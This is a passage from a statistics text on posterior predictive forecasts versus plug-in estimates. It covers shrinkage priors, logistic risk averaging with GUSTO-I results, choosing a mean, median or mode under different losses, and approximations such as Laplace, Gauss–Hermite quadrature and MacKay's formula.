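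The averaged forecast therefore scores at least as well, on average, as a forecast based on a single w drawn at random from the posterior. George and colleagues credit Akaike with an observation of this kind in 1978. The result holds even if the model is wrong, but a carefully chosen single value of w could still do better.

The flat prior is not always the best one to average over. George and colleagues gave a direct proof in 2006 that the flat-prior prediction is minimax, meaning that no other method has a smaller worst-case expected loss. Brown, George and Xu proved in *Admissible Predictive Density Estimation* (2008) that no method dominates it when there are one or two unknown means. With three or more, it can be dominated, just as least squares can be when the aim is to estimate the means. Fumiyasu Komaki showed in 2001 that, in this case, a prediction based on Stein's shrinkage prior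 has a smaller expected loss for every set of true means.

An identity that Brown and colleagues proved connects the two problems. Let v₀ be the variance of each estimated mean now, and v₁ its variance once the new reading is included. For any suitable prior, the reduction in prediction loss compared with the flat prior is

½ ∫ (reduction in squared error at variance v) / v² dv, from v₁ to v₀

Here, the reduction in squared error is how much the posterior mean improves on least squares when each estimate has variance v. A prior that gives better estimates at every variance in this range must also give better predictions.

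With ten means and a leverage of 1, for example, the average loss is 5.0 nats for the plug-in prediction and 3.5 for the flat-prior prediction. Under Stein's prior it is only 0.7 if all the true means are at the prior's centre, though this advantage fades as they move away. So when there are many unknowns and a good point to shrink them towards, switching from a flat prior to a shrinkage prior can reduce the loss more than switching from the plug-in prediction to flat-prior averaging.

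Brown and colleagues also proved that in this Gaussian problem every method that cannot be dominated is a Bayesian prediction for some prior, possibly one that doesn't integrate to one. But not every prior is a good choice. A very confident prior in the wrong place can give terrible forecasts that no other method dominates, because they are better than the alternatives in the few cases where the prior is right.

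### When averaging moves the centre

The height of the parabola at x = 2 is 4w, so its average is four times the average of w. If the predicted quantity is instead a curved function of the parameters, averaging the function gives a different result from applying the function to the average parameters. Jensen's inequality describes this difference, which matters most when predicting probabilities.

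Logistic regression predicts the risk of an event as

risk = 1/(1 + exp(−η))

where η, the log-odds, is a weighted sum of a person's characteristics. Suppose that the data leave two equally plausible values of η for a patient, 1 and 3. The corresponding risks are 73 and 95 per cent, which average to 84 per cent. The plug-in method puts the average η of 2 into the formula and gets 88 per cent. For a low-risk patient whose η is either −1 or −3, the averaged risk is 16 per cent and the plug-in risk is 12 per cent. In both cases averaging moves the risk towards 50 per cent, because the S-shaped curve flattens out towards 0 and 1. An error in η that makes the risk more extreme therefore changes it less than an equal error in the other direction.

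Sadatsafavi and Riley examined this shift in medical risk models. The inequality in their paper has the wrong sign for risks above one half, but their description of the shift is correct. The shift occurs even under a flat prior and grows with the uncertainty in η. For a single yes-or-no outcome, the averaged risk fully specifies the posterior predictive distribution because it determines the probabilities of both outcomes. That distribution has no separate width to correct, so the shift is the only gain from averaging.

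The shift can change a decision. For a patient with a plug-in risk of 1.5 per cent and a standard error of 1 for η, the averaged risk is about 2.4 per cent. With a treatment threshold of 2 per cent, doctors would treat this patient only if they used the averaged risk.

Sadatsafavi and Riley measured the benefit with data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack treatments with 40,830 patients, 7 per cent of whom died within 30 days. They repeatedly fitted a model with seven predictors to small random subsets and tested it on the remaining patients. Their main measure was net benefit, which counts the patients correctly selected for treatment and subtracts a penalty for unnecessary treatments. In the table, zero means that the model is no better than treating everyone or treating no one, whichever is better. The models in the table were fitted to 250 patients, of whom about 17 died. The Jeffreys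 prior, a standard choice, mildly penalises extreme predictions.

| Model | Treat above 2% risk | Treat above 5% risk | Treat above 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, plug-in | −0.019 | 0.192 | 0.291 |
| Flat prior, averaged | 0.022 | 0.223 | 0.298 |
| Jeffreys prior, plug-in | 0.014 | 0.216 | 0.305 |
| Jeffreys prior, averaged | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.309 |

At the 2 per cent threshold, the plug-in model is worse than treating everyone, but averaging makes it useful. Sadatsafavi and Riley estimate that the plug-in model would need about 520 patients to do as well as averaging does with 250. The gain from averaging at this threshold falls from 0.040 with 250 patients to 0.003 with 1,000.

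But the table also shows that averaging and shrinkage are partial substitutes. A plug-in prediction with the mild penalty gives about four fifths of the improvement at the 2 per cent threshold. At the 10 per cent threshold it does better than averaging under a flat prior. Averaging on top of the penalty still helps at all three thresholds, but by less than 0.01. The large gain from averaging under a flat prior therefore comes partly from correcting overfitting, which a penalty can also do.

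Moving risks towards 50 per cent can also make them less accurate. In an unpenalized logistic regression, the average plug-in risk equals the observed death rate among the patients used to fit the model. Averaging over the posterior breaks this match. When an event is rare, most risks are below 50 per cent, so averaging raises most of them. In the small GUSTO samples, the averaged risks under a flat prior had a larger mean squared error than the plug-in risks, even though they led to better treatment decisions. Averaging is optimal if the parameters come from the prior, but a flat prior on the coefficients gives too much weight to implausibly strong effects.

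### What the prior adds to the forecast

For the parabola, we can compare the gain from the prior with the gain from width on the same scale. The table gives the average loss for a new reading at x = 2 when σ is 0.1 and the experimenters draw w from their two groups.

| Forecast | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Plug-in, least-squares value of w | 488 |
| Plug-in, most probable w under the experimenters' prior | 324 |
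| Posterior prediction, flat prior | 3.4 |
| Posterior prediction, experimenters' prior | 1.7 |

Accounting for the uncertainty in w removes almost all of the loss. The experimenters' prior then lowers the loss by another 1.8 nats, so the actual reading typically gets about six times the density it had under the flat prior. That is a large improvement for anyone acting on the forecast, although it looks tiny beside the plug-in losses.

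The prior helps much less without averaging. The most probable w has the wrong sign about 10 per cent of the time, and each such error lowers the log score by more than 3,000 nats, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. The most probable w would do better under a milder score, since it is usually close to the truth.

A forecast that keeps only the mean and variance of the posterior prediction might retain most of the gain. In *Predictive densities for multivariate normal models based on extended models*, Okudo and Komaki (2022) use the Gaussian with that mean and variance, which is the best Gaussian forecast under the KL divergence. With Gaussian data and a flat prior, this changes nothing because the posterior prediction is already Gaussian. With Stein's prior, the exact prediction has a complicated form, but they prove that the Gaussian version still beats the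 flat-prior prediction when the new readings are very noisy. Their simulations suggest that it does so more widely.

The shortcut fails when the posterior has two separate peaks. For the invented readings, the matching Gaussian is centred at 1.2 with a standard deviation of 3.8. Its density is highest where a new reading almost never falls, and it scores about 1.6 nats worse than the two-peaked forecast. It has nearly the right overall spread but loses most of what the prior contributed.

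### Predicting several outcomes together

To predict one yes-or-no outcome, a forecaster needs only the posterior mean of its probability. The chance that several outcomes occur together also depends on the rest of the posterior. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) illustrates this with four components of the same type. Each fails with probability θ, independently of the others once θ is known, and the posterior mean of θ is 0.1.

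If θ is known to be exactly 0.1, the probability that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that θ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, which leaves its mean at 0.1. The probability becomes

½ (0.01⁴ + 0.19⁴) ≈ 0.00065

This is six and a half times as high, because a bad batch raises the probability that all four fail by much more than a good batch lowers it.

For two components, the posterior probability that both fail is the plug-in value plus the variance of θ:

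E(θ² | D) = (posterior mean)² + (posterior variance)

In the example this is 0.01 + 0.0081 = 0.0181. The probability that the second component fails rises from 10 per cent to 18 per cent if the first one fails, because a failure is evidence of a bad batch. A plug-in prediction gives the second component the same probability of failure whether or not the first one fails. The probability that three components all fail is the third moment of the posterior (the average of θ³), for four it is the fourth moment, and so on. If we know only that the mean is 0.1, the probability that all four fail could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.1. The upper limit applies if there is a 10 per cent chance that every component fails and a 90 per cent chance that none does.

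The uncertainty also raises the chance of no failures among the four, from 66 per cent when θ is exactly 0.1 to 70 per cent when θ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19. The expected number of failures is 0.4 in both cases, so checking the average failure rate would not reveal the difference. An engineer who installed four components so that one could fail safely would overestimate the protection they provide by assuming that θ is exactly 0.1.

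The effect is sometimes smaller. Polson and Zantedeschi also consider five yes-or-no observations with two successes, using the Jeffreys prior. The posterior probability that the next two are both failures is 0.375, and the plug-in value is 0.340. Using the plug-in value to predict whether both are failures loses 0.0026 nats. For a run of four failures, the loss is 0.021 nats, eight times as large but still small.

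Aitchison's general theorem guarantees that the posterior prediction beats the plug-in on average over the prior. Polson and Zantedeschi state that for two or more outcomes it does so for every true value of θ, which is too strong. For a counterexample, suppose the probability of heads has a flat prior and a single coin toss comes up heads, so the posterior mean is 2/3. For the next two tosses, the plug-in gives probabilities of 4/9 for two heads, 1/9 for two tails and 2/9 for each mixed order. The posterior prediction gives 1/2 for two heads and 1/6 for each of the others. If the coin is fair, the plug-in loses 0.118 nats and the posterior prediction loses 0.131. By symmetry, the losses are the same if the first toss comes up tails. Averaged over the flat prior, the posterior prediction is better by about 0.03 nats.

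The same dependence arises with measurements. Under a flat prior and σ = 0.1, a new reading of the parabola at x = 2 has a predictive standard deviation of 3.1. Two new readings there will almost agree, because both come from the same parabola. Their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14, whereas treating them as independent would give 4.4. For averages, assuming independence understates the uncertainty instead. The mean of a hundred new readings at x = 2 still has a standard deviation of 3.1, because averaging does not reduce the current uncertainty about w, but treating the readings as independent would give 0.31.

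For m new readings at the same position, the joint plug-in prediction has an average loss of mh/2, and the joint posterior prediction has an average loss of ½ log(1 + mh). After five readings of a mean, the posterior prediction for one more reading is better by only 0.009 nats. For ten more readings predicted jointly, the average loss is 1.0 nat for the plug-in prediction and 0.55 for the posterior prediction, a difference fifty times as large. Multiplying ten separate posterior predictions gives an average loss of 0.91, so most of the advantage comes from keeping the same unknown mean in all ten forecasts. Simulating such a batch correctly requires drawing one parameter value from the posterior and generating all the new readings from it before drawing another.

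## Reporting one number: mean, median or mode

Many uses of a forecast need a single number. A shop orders one quantity of stock, and a doctor tells a patient one risk. Which number to take from a posterior depends on what errors cost. A loss function L(r, f) specifies this by giving the cost of reporting r when the true value is f. We don't know f, so we average the cost over the posterior and choose the r with the smallest average:

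expected loss of r = ∫ L(r, f) p(f | D) df

The choice of loss function hardly matters when the posterior is a narrow, symmetric bell curve, but matters a great deal when it is broad and skewed or has several peaks, as is common with sparse, noisy data.

### Four answers for one parabola

Suppose the four dots come from the highest noise level, σ = 0.4, and give ŵ = 2.5. This is an ordinary result for a parabola with w = 1, because the standard error of ŵ is 3.1. Least squares predicts a height of 10 at x = 2. Under the experimenters' prior, the posterior for the height has two peaks, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. The peak near 4 has 62.5 per cent of the probability, and the peak near −4 has the rest.

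| Report | Height at x = 2 | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Chance of being within 0.5 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 1.0 | 15.1 | 3.7 | practically 0 |
| Posterior median | 3.7 | 22.2 | 3.1 | 40% |
| Posterior mode | 4.0 | 24.1 | 3.2 | 49% |
| Least squares | 10 | 95.9 | 9.0 | practically 0 |

The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error, the median has the smallest expected absolute error, and the mode is most likely to be very close to the true value. Least squares does badly on all three measures because it ignores the prior.

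### Squared error and the mean

Under squared error, the expected loss splits into two parts:

E[(r − f)² | D] = var(f | D) + (r − E[f | D])²

The variance doesn't depend on the report, and the other term is zero when r is the posterior mean. The mean is therefore the best report for any posterior with a finite variance.

For the parabola, this gives a strange answer, 1.0. The posterior probability that the height lies within 1 of that value is about one in five million, so nobody who understood the problem would believe that the curve passes through it. But the mean still has a lower average squared error than a report of 4. If the parabola opens downwards, which has a probability of 37.5 per cent, reporting 4 gives an error of 8 and a squared error of 64, so the average is 24. Reporting 1 always gives a moderate error, either 3 or 5, but avoids the much larger error of 8. Its squared errors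 are 9 and 25, which average only 15 when weighted by the same probabilities.

Whether to report the mean depends on whether squared error reflects how much errors matter in practice. If a ball could land in either of two places, standing at the mean position between them won't help someone catch it. But the mean is useful for forecasting the total of many separate quantities, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Medians and modes do not generally add up this way.

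Squared error isn't the only loss that leads to the mean. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, describes a whole family of them, which Leonard Savage characterized in 1971. Take any convex function φ, meaning one that curves upwards, and define

L(r, f) = φ(f) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(f − r)

where φ′ is the slope of φ. This is the gap at f between φ and the straight line that touches it at r. Choosing φ(r) = r² gives squared error. If m is the posterior mean, the extra expected loss from reporting r instead of m is

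φ(m) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(m − r)

This is never negative, because a convex function never falls below its tangent lines. Savage proved that, under mild conditions, no other losses make the mean the best number to report for every distribution.

### Absolute error, unequal costs and quantiles

Now let the cost be the size of the miss, |r − f|. Raising the report by a small amount ε adds ε to the cost wherever the true value lies below r and saves ε wherever it lies above. The expected loss changes by

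ε [P(f < r | D) − P(f > r | D)]

The expected absolute error stops falling when the true value is equally likely to lie above or below the estimate, which happens at the posterior median. In the parabola example, the lower peak holds 37.5 per cent of the probability, so reaching the median takes another 12.5 per cent from the lower side of the upper peak. This puts the median at 3.7, a little below the mode.

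Misses in one direction often cost more than misses in the other. Running out of a vaccine may be worse than having some left over. If each unit of underestimation costs a and each unit of overestimation costs b, the same argument gives

P(f < r | D) = a/(a + b)

The best report is therefore a quantile of the posterior. If the penalty for underestimates is three times that for overestimates, the best report is the value with 75 per cent of the probability below it, which is 4.1 for the parabola. Reversing the penalties makes it the value with 25 per cent below it, which is −3.8. The best report moves from one peak to the other even though the data and the prior stay the same. The switch happens when the penalty for an overestimate is about 1.7 times that for an underestimate, which equals the odds that the parabola opens upwards.

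### Scoring forecasts with the wrong loss

People often ask for a "best estimate" without specifying a loss function, and someone else later scores the answers with whatever error measure is customary. Gneiting shows by simulation how badly this can work. Three forecasters predict the daily value of a volatile asset, which is the square of a Gaussian variable whose variance changes from day to day. One knows the process and always reports the true mean of the day's distribution. Another always says 5, and the third always says 0.05. The table gives their average scores over 100,000 days. Relative error here is the absolute error divided by the forecast.

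| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean for the day | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Best report for the measure in use | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The informed forecaster does worse than a constant forecast on two of the three measures. The distribution is very skewed, with a median 0.455 times its mean, so the mean is too high a forecast on most days. The forecaster could have beaten the constant on absolute error by reporting the median, and on relative error by reporting 2.37 times the mean.

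Absolute percentage error, which divides the size of the forecast error by the outcome, is worse still. Forecasters do best under this measure by reporting a number as close to zero as possible, because the error then never exceeds 100 per cent. Yet in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44 and 52 per cent of respondents used it. He recommends either telling forecasters the loss in advance or asking them for a named feature of their distribution, such as the mean or a particular quantile, and then scoring it with a loss suited to that feature.

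The warning also applies to comparisons of Bayesian and least-squares predictions. Even when the posterior is exactly right, its mean can have a larger absolute error than a cruder estimate, so a fair comparison uses the posterior summary that is best for the chosen error measure.

### All-or-nothing loss and the mode

The mode, or MAP estimate, is the value with the highest posterior density. Its usual justification is an all-or-nothing loss, which is zero if the report lies within δ of the truth and one otherwise. The expected loss is then

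1 − P(|f − r| < δ | D)

so the best report is the centre of the window of width 2δ that contains the most probability. As *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) explains, for a fixed δ this is the midpoint of the "modal interval", which need not be the mode. With δ = 0.5, the best window for the parabola is centred on 4.0, the same as the mode. With δ = 5, the best report is about 0.05, because a window centred there covers nearly all of both peaks.

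The best report need not approach the mode as δ shrinks. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (Bassett and Deride, 2016) gives a counterexample with a continuous density. Several textbooks state that the best report always approaches the mode, which seems to follow because the probability in a tiny window is roughly 2δ times the density at its centre.

Their density is highest at zero, where a sharp spike reaches 1. Near each whole number n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it has a flat-topped bump of height 1 − 1/2ⁿ and width of about 1/2ⁿ. The bumps become narrower and taller as n increases, but never reach 1. The spike holds a third of the probability and the bumps hold the rest.

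A window of width 0.01 centred on zero contains a probability of 0.0093, because the density drops noticeably within it. The same window fits on the flat top of the sixth bump, where it contains 0.0098. If the width shrinks to 0.001, the best place for the window is the ninth bump. As the width goes to zero, the best number to report moves towards infinity, although the mode stays at zero.

The usual argument fails because it assumes that if one function approaches another at each point, the location of its maximum must approach the location of the other's maximum too. Bassett and Deride rule out the problem by requiring that, for some level, the values with a density above it form a bounded set that contains a small interval (or a small ball, if there are several unknowns). In their example, infinitely many bumps rise above every level below 1, so the set is unbounded for any such level.

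The counterexample corrects the theory but has little effect on ordinary data analysis. The condition holds for every density that only falls away from its peak, including every Gaussian posterior, and for any continuous density that fades to zero far from the centre, including the two-peaked one for the parabola. Bassett and Deride also prove that, if the density is finite everywhere, the mode is always a limit of almost optimal reports. In the example, the window at zero contains only 0.0005 less probability than the best one.

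A more practical weakness is that the mode depends on the height of a peak, not on how much probability the peak contains. Suppose a posterior has 10 per cent of its probability in a bell curve with standard deviation 0.01 and 90 per cent in a distant bell curve with standard deviation 1. The narrow curve is about eleven times as high, so it contains the mode. Reporting the mode then makes sense only if an answer has to be almost exactly right to be useful.

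Forecasts of the mode are also hard to evaluate. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) cites a 2014 proof by Heinrich that no single loss function makes the mode the best report for every continuous distribution. Squared error does this for the mean and absolute error for the median, so average scores can identify the better forecaster of either. For the mode, one can only score whether the outcome falls within a small tolerance of the forecast, which is an approximation.

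A small change in the data can also make the median and the mode jump. At the highest noise level, raising ŵ from −0.2 to 0.2, about an eighth of its standard error, raises the probability of an upward parabola only from 49 to 51 per cent. Yet the mode jumps from −4 to 4 and the median from −3.2 to 3.2, while the mean moves only from −0.08 to 0.08.

### Changing the scale of the unknown

An analyst can describe the noise in a set of readings by its standard deviation σ, its variance σ² or the logarithm of σ. These carry the same information, so one might expect the best estimate to be the same for all three. For the mode it isn't, because density is probability per unit of the scale, and a non-linear change of scale stretches some units more than others. For the logarithm, the rule is

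p(log σ | D) = σ × p(σ | D)

The extra factor of σ raises the density at large values relative to small ones, which moves the peak upwards.

The invented readings used earlier provide an example. Their true σ was 0.1, and the squared gaps left after fitting the parabola added up to S = 0.0120. With priors that are flat in w and in log σ, averaging over w leaves

p(σ | D) ∝ σ⁻⁴ exp(−S/2σ²)

The peak is at σ² = S/4, or σ = 0.055, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate. On the log scale, the power −4 becomes −3 and the peak moves to σ² = S/3, or σ = 0.063. The table gives the best reports on three scales, converted back to σ.

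| Scale of the report | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ² | 0.049 | 0.071 | 0.110 |
| σ | 0.055 | 0.071 | 0.088 |
| log σ | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.076 |

The mean changes even more than the mode, because the average of a curved function differs from the function of the average. The median stays the same on any scale that preserves order, because half the probability still lies below it. If the new quantity doesn't preserve order, the median can change too. In the parabola example, the median of w is 0.92, whose square is 0.84, but the median of w² is about 1.0 because squaring removes the distinction between upward and downward parabolas.

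The choice of scale is part of the choice of loss, although the mean's dependence on scale is sometimes used as an argument against it. Squared error in σ² penalizes an overestimate of the noise differently from squared error in log σ, so the two need not have the same best report. Likewise, the mode of σ suits someone who wants to be within a tiny fixed distance of the truth, while the mode of log σ suits someone who wants to be within a tiny fixed percentage.

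A MAP estimate can depend on the scale used for the parameter, even when the prior is flat on one of the scales. Maximum likelihood picks out the same value on every scale, because relabelling the parameter values leaves the likelihood unchanged. Anyone who calls a MAP estimate "the most probable value" should also say which scale they used.

### When to treat a patient

In a decision between two actions, the costs themselves determine which summary of the posterior to use. Suppose that a treatment brings a benefit b to a patient who would otherwise have a heart attack, and does harm h, through side effects or cost, to a patient who would not. If the patient's risk p were known, the expected gain from treatment would be

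b p − h (1 − p)

When p is uncertain, we average this gain over the posterior. The expression contains p only to the first power, so the average depends only on the posterior mean risk, E(p | D). Treatment has a positive expected gain when

E(p | D) > h/(b + h)

Sadatsafavi and Riley use this derivation, which builds on work by Pauker and Kassirer, to argue that a risk model should report the posterior mean. If the benefit is 19 times the harm, for example, the threshold is 5 per cent.

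The median can give the wrong decision. A patient's risk might be 1 per cent with probability 0.6 and 15 per cent with probability 0.4. The median is then 1 per cent, far below the threshold, but the mean is 6.6 per cent, which is above it. Among 1,000 such patients, an average of 66 would have a heart attack. Treating everyone would do 66 × 19 = 1,254 units of good and 934 units of harm.

If the posterior for the log-odds is a bell curve, its centre is also its median, and converting log-odds to risk preserves the order. The usual plug-in risk is therefore the posterior median of the risk, not its mean or mode, as Sadatsafavi and Riley note. The median is the right number to report under absolute error, but a treatment decision with fixed benefits and harms needs the mean.

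Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give an example in which the plug-in risk and the mean risk lead to opposite decisions. A man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5 per cent. The fitted logistic equation gives a plug-in risk of 5.1 per cent, so he would have the biopsy. Riley and colleagues then bootstrapped the model, refitting it to many random resamples of the data, and they liken the resulting distribution of risks to a posterior distribution. Its mean is 4.7 per cent, so he would decline the biopsy if he used the mean.

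The fall from 5.1 to 4.7 per cent is surprising, because averaging over a bell curve for the log-odds raises a small risk. The risk fell because the bootstrap distribution is centred lower than the fitted equation would suggest, with a median of 4.3 per cent. Taking the mean instead of the median did raise the risk, from 4.3 to 4.7 per cent. The example is therefore weaker evidence for averaging itself than it first appears.

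The average loss from the biopsy is also small for this man. With a mean risk of 4.7 per cent, the formula gives a loss of about 0.3 per cent of the benefit of a biopsy that finds a cancer. Small losses are typical of reversals near the threshold, where both options have almost the same expected value. Riley and colleagues expect most reversals to occur there, particularly when the risk distribution is very skewed. Larger losses require a large gap between the plug-in risk and the mean, and therefore a very uncertain risk.

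Sadatsafavi and Riley give the example of a 61-year-old heart-attack patient they call Sam. They fitted several models to 500 patients, 27 of whom had died, and considered a treatment threshold of 4 per cent. With the mildly penalizing Jeffreys prior, Sam's risk of death was 3.6 per cent by the plug-in method and 4.0 per cent after averaging, which reaches the threshold only to the one decimal place reported. The choice of prior or penalty made a larger difference, as the plug-in risk was 3.2 per cent with a flat prior and 5.0 per cent with a ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation.

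The threshold rule assumes that the decision is final. If the doctor can order another test first, the width of the posterior matters as well as its mean, because a test is most useful when its result could change the decision. Riley and colleagues suggest looking at how much of the distribution lies on each side of the threshold. If 60 per cent lies below and 40 per cent above, more information may be worth getting. In one of their models, also fitted to 500 heart-attack patients, a patient with an estimated risk of 24 per cent had a 95 per cent interval from about 8 to 58 per cent, which the estimate alone would not show. They nevertheless advise against giving every patient an interval by default, since some find it confusing or distressing.

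### What people do with the parabola

Jegminat and colleagues used the parabola problem to test whether people keep the whole posterior in mind or settle on one value of w. Their main experiment had seven participants, aged 21 to 27. On each trial, a participant saw the four dots and, with no time limit, used the arrow keys to move a fifth dot at x = 2 up or down to where the parabola should pass.

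Each participant completed 400 trials at each of the three noise levels, with 20 different sets of dots each shown 20 times in random order. The repetition gave the experimenters a distribution of answers to identical data, which they could compare with the distribution that each model predicted. They used nearly noiseless dots to measure each participant's imprecision in placing the fifth dot, and added this imprecision to every model. They did not tune any other parameter to the answers.

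Each model predicted from the least-squares w, the most probable w, the full posterior, or the prior alone. Another version used the full posterior but estimated σ from the scatter of the four dots. Each model's score was the log of the probability it assigned to a participant's answers.

The full posterior was the best model on average at the lowest and middle noise levels, although at the lowest level the most probable w described three of the seven participants slightly better. At the highest level, the full posterior did about as well as the prior alone, as expected when the dots contain little information. Both single-value models did poorly at the middle and highest levels, where the answers split into two clusters.

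In a second experiment, four new participants faced a vaguer prior, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each centre instead of 0.1. The full posterior and the prior alone again fitted about equally well.

The participants' answers looked more like random draws from the posterior predictive distribution, a strategy psychologists call probability matching, than like attempts to minimize squared error. For dots with ŵ = 2.5 at the highest noise level, a person minimizing squared error would put the fifth dot near 1.0 every time, apart from small slips of the hand. Sampling fitted the answers better than minimizing squared error for every model and in every condition.

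Answering with a random draw from the posterior for the height is inefficient. The draw has exactly twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean, about 30 instead of 15 in this case, and falls within 0.5 of the truth only a third of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the mode. The experiment suggests that people can account for parameter uncertainty, but not that they use it to give the best single answer.

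Most of the evidence for the full posterior comes from the two clusters of answers. When Jegminat and colleagues kept only the answers in the larger cluster, and only where the models favoured the same direction, the full posterior still did better at the lowest noise level and with the vaguer prior. At the middle and highest noise levels of the main experiment, no model was clearly better, and one participant accounted for most of the average difference at the middle level.

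As the noise increased, the full posterior also predicted more variation than the participants showed. For some very noisy sets of dots, a participant gave almost the same answer all 20 times, possibly because the dots happened to lie close to a parabola and the participant took the noise to be low. The version that estimated σ from the dots reproduced the overall pattern of variation better but was worse at predicting the answers to particular sets.

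One experiment had seven participants and the other had four, so the results are weak evidence about people in general. In a published *Correction*, Jegminat, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2022) replaced an incorrect figure showing the components of the variation in the answers. They did not mention any change to the comparison of the models.

A more serious doubt concerns the explanation of the two clusters. Jegminat and colleagues tested only one loss, squared error, and all their models assumed that participants calculate without error. But when the odds are nearly even, a small error in judging them can move the median or the mode from one side to the other. A person who always reported the more probable direction, but judged the odds slightly differently each time, would also produce two clusters. Jegminat and colleagues discuss this possibility, which they call noisy inference, but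 did not test it because that would have required fitting an extra parameter to the answers.

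## Computing the posterior prediction

With one unknown, as in the parabola problem, a posterior is easy to compute on a grid of a thousand values. A grid that fine for eight unknowns would need 10²⁴ evaluations, so in practice people use formulas, approximations or random draws. The methods that need less computation are often good enough, but some fail without warning.

### Exact formulas for linear models

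If a curve is linear in its unknowns, the errors are Gaussian with known σ, and the prior is Gaussian, then the posterior is Gaussian too. Let X be the matrix from the normal equation, with one row for each reading. Give the coefficients independent priors with variance t², and list their centres in m. The posterior covariance C and mean b are

C = (XᵀX/σ² + I/t²)⁻¹

b = C (Xᵀy/σ² + m/t²)

For a new reading, let u be the row that its position would add to X. The forecast is Gaussian with

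mean = uᵀb, variance = uᵀCu + σ²

Nuclear TALENT gives an example with only two readings, −3 at x = −2 and 3 at x = 1. Least squares fits both exactly with intercept 1 and slope 2, which leaves no residuals for estimating the noise. With σ = 0.5 and priors centred on zero with standard deviation 5, the posterior means are almost the same, 0.992 for the intercept and 1.994 for the slope. The posterior prediction for a new reading at x = 4 is 8.97, with a standard deviation of 1.22.

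This calculation needs the whole matrix C, including the covariance between intercept and slope. The fitted height has a standard deviation of 1.12 at x = 4 and 0.90 at x = −4, which is closer to the data. Using only the separate standard errors of the two coefficients would give 1.01 at both points.

The formulas also work for the two-humped prior for the parabola, because each hump is a Gaussian. We apply them once to each hump and weight the two results by their marginal likelihoods, as in model averaging.

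The computation is exact, so the only risk is that the model is wrong. Like least-squares standard errors, C does not depend on the values of the readings, so only checking the residuals would reveal a bad fit.

### A bell curve fitted at the peak

Logistic regression has no such formula, because its likelihood is not Gaussian in the coefficients. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a bell curve that has the same peak and the same curvature there. For one unknown θ with its peak at θ̂, the variance s² of the bell curve is given by

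1/s² = −(second derivative of log p(θ | D) at θ̂)

With several unknowns, a matrix of second derivatives replaces the single second derivative. Standard software already computes this matrix to obtain standard errors, so the approximation takes almost no extra computation. Sadatsafavi and Riley recommend it for medical risk models partly because the result is easy to publish. Their heart-attack model has eight coefficients, so describing the bell curve takes 44 numbers, whereas the 4,000 posterior draws from their sampling software take 32,000.

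They consider the approximation reliable when there are many more patients than predictors, no predictor duplicates the others, and no combination of predictors separates patients who had the event from those who did not. If a combination does separate them, the likelihood keeps rising as the coefficients grow, so the posterior under a flat prior has no peak. The usual sign of separation is a very large coefficient with an even larger standard error. A proper prior restores the peak. Sadatsafavi and Riley describe one, the log-F prior, which an analyst can impose by adding two weighted imaginary patients for each predictor, so ordinary software can fit the model.

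Approximating a lopsided posterior with a bell curve causes a less visible failure. Suppose one of ten patients died and the model has no predictors, only an unknown log-odds with a flat prior. The posterior for the log-odds peaks at a risk of 10 per cent, and the bell curve centred there has a standard deviation of 1.05. Averaging the risk over this curve gives 13.7 per cent. The exact posterior average is 10 per cent, because the true posterior has a longer tail towards low risks than the symmetric curve does. With ten deaths among 100 patients, the approximate average is 10.4 per cent and the exact average is still 10 per cent.

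Exact averaging under a flat prior preserves the match between predicted and observed deaths in the fitted data. With this prior, the slope of the posterior with respect to the intercept equals the posterior times the gap between observed and predicted deaths. The posterior falls to zero as the intercept grows large in either direction, so its slope integrates to zero, and the average gap must be zero. Under a flat prior, the mismatch in Sadatsafavi and Riley's results therefore comes from the Laplace approximation, although they attribute it to averaging itself. Their fully sampled ridge model, which does not use the approximation, kept predicted and observed deaths about equal.

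The approximation did better on intervals. In simulations, 95 per cent intervals for individual risks had 94 to 96 per cent coverage under three of the four priors, even with only 2.5 events per predictor. Coverage fell to about 92 per cent for the approximate ridge model, whose penalty also had to be estimated from the data.

### Averaging a risk without simulation

Once the coefficients have a bell-shaped posterior, so does each patient's log-odds η, with some mean μ and standard deviation s. Averaging the risk is then a problem in one dimension, however many predictors there are. Gauss–Hermite quadrature replaces the integral with a weighted sum at fixed points:

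average risk ≈ (1/√π) Σ wₖ f(μ + √2 s xₖ)

where f is the logistic curve that converts log-odds to a risk, and standard tables list the positions xₖ and weights wₖ. With three points, it becomes

average risk ≈ ⅔ f(μ) + ⅙ f(μ + √3 s) + ⅙ f(μ − √3 s)

For the earlier patient with a plug-in risk of 1.5 per cent and s = 1, the three risks are 1.5, 7.9 and 0.3 per cent, and their weighted average is 2.4 per cent. Sadatsafavi and Riley report that 20 to 30 points give practically the same answer as high-precision integration.

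The physicist David MacKay proposed an even shorter formula, which shrinks the log-odds towards zero before converting it to a risk:

average risk ≈ f(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

The table compares the methods for three patients, each with s = 1.

| Plug-in risk | Three-point quadrature | Many-point quadrature | MacKay's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 10% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
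| 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

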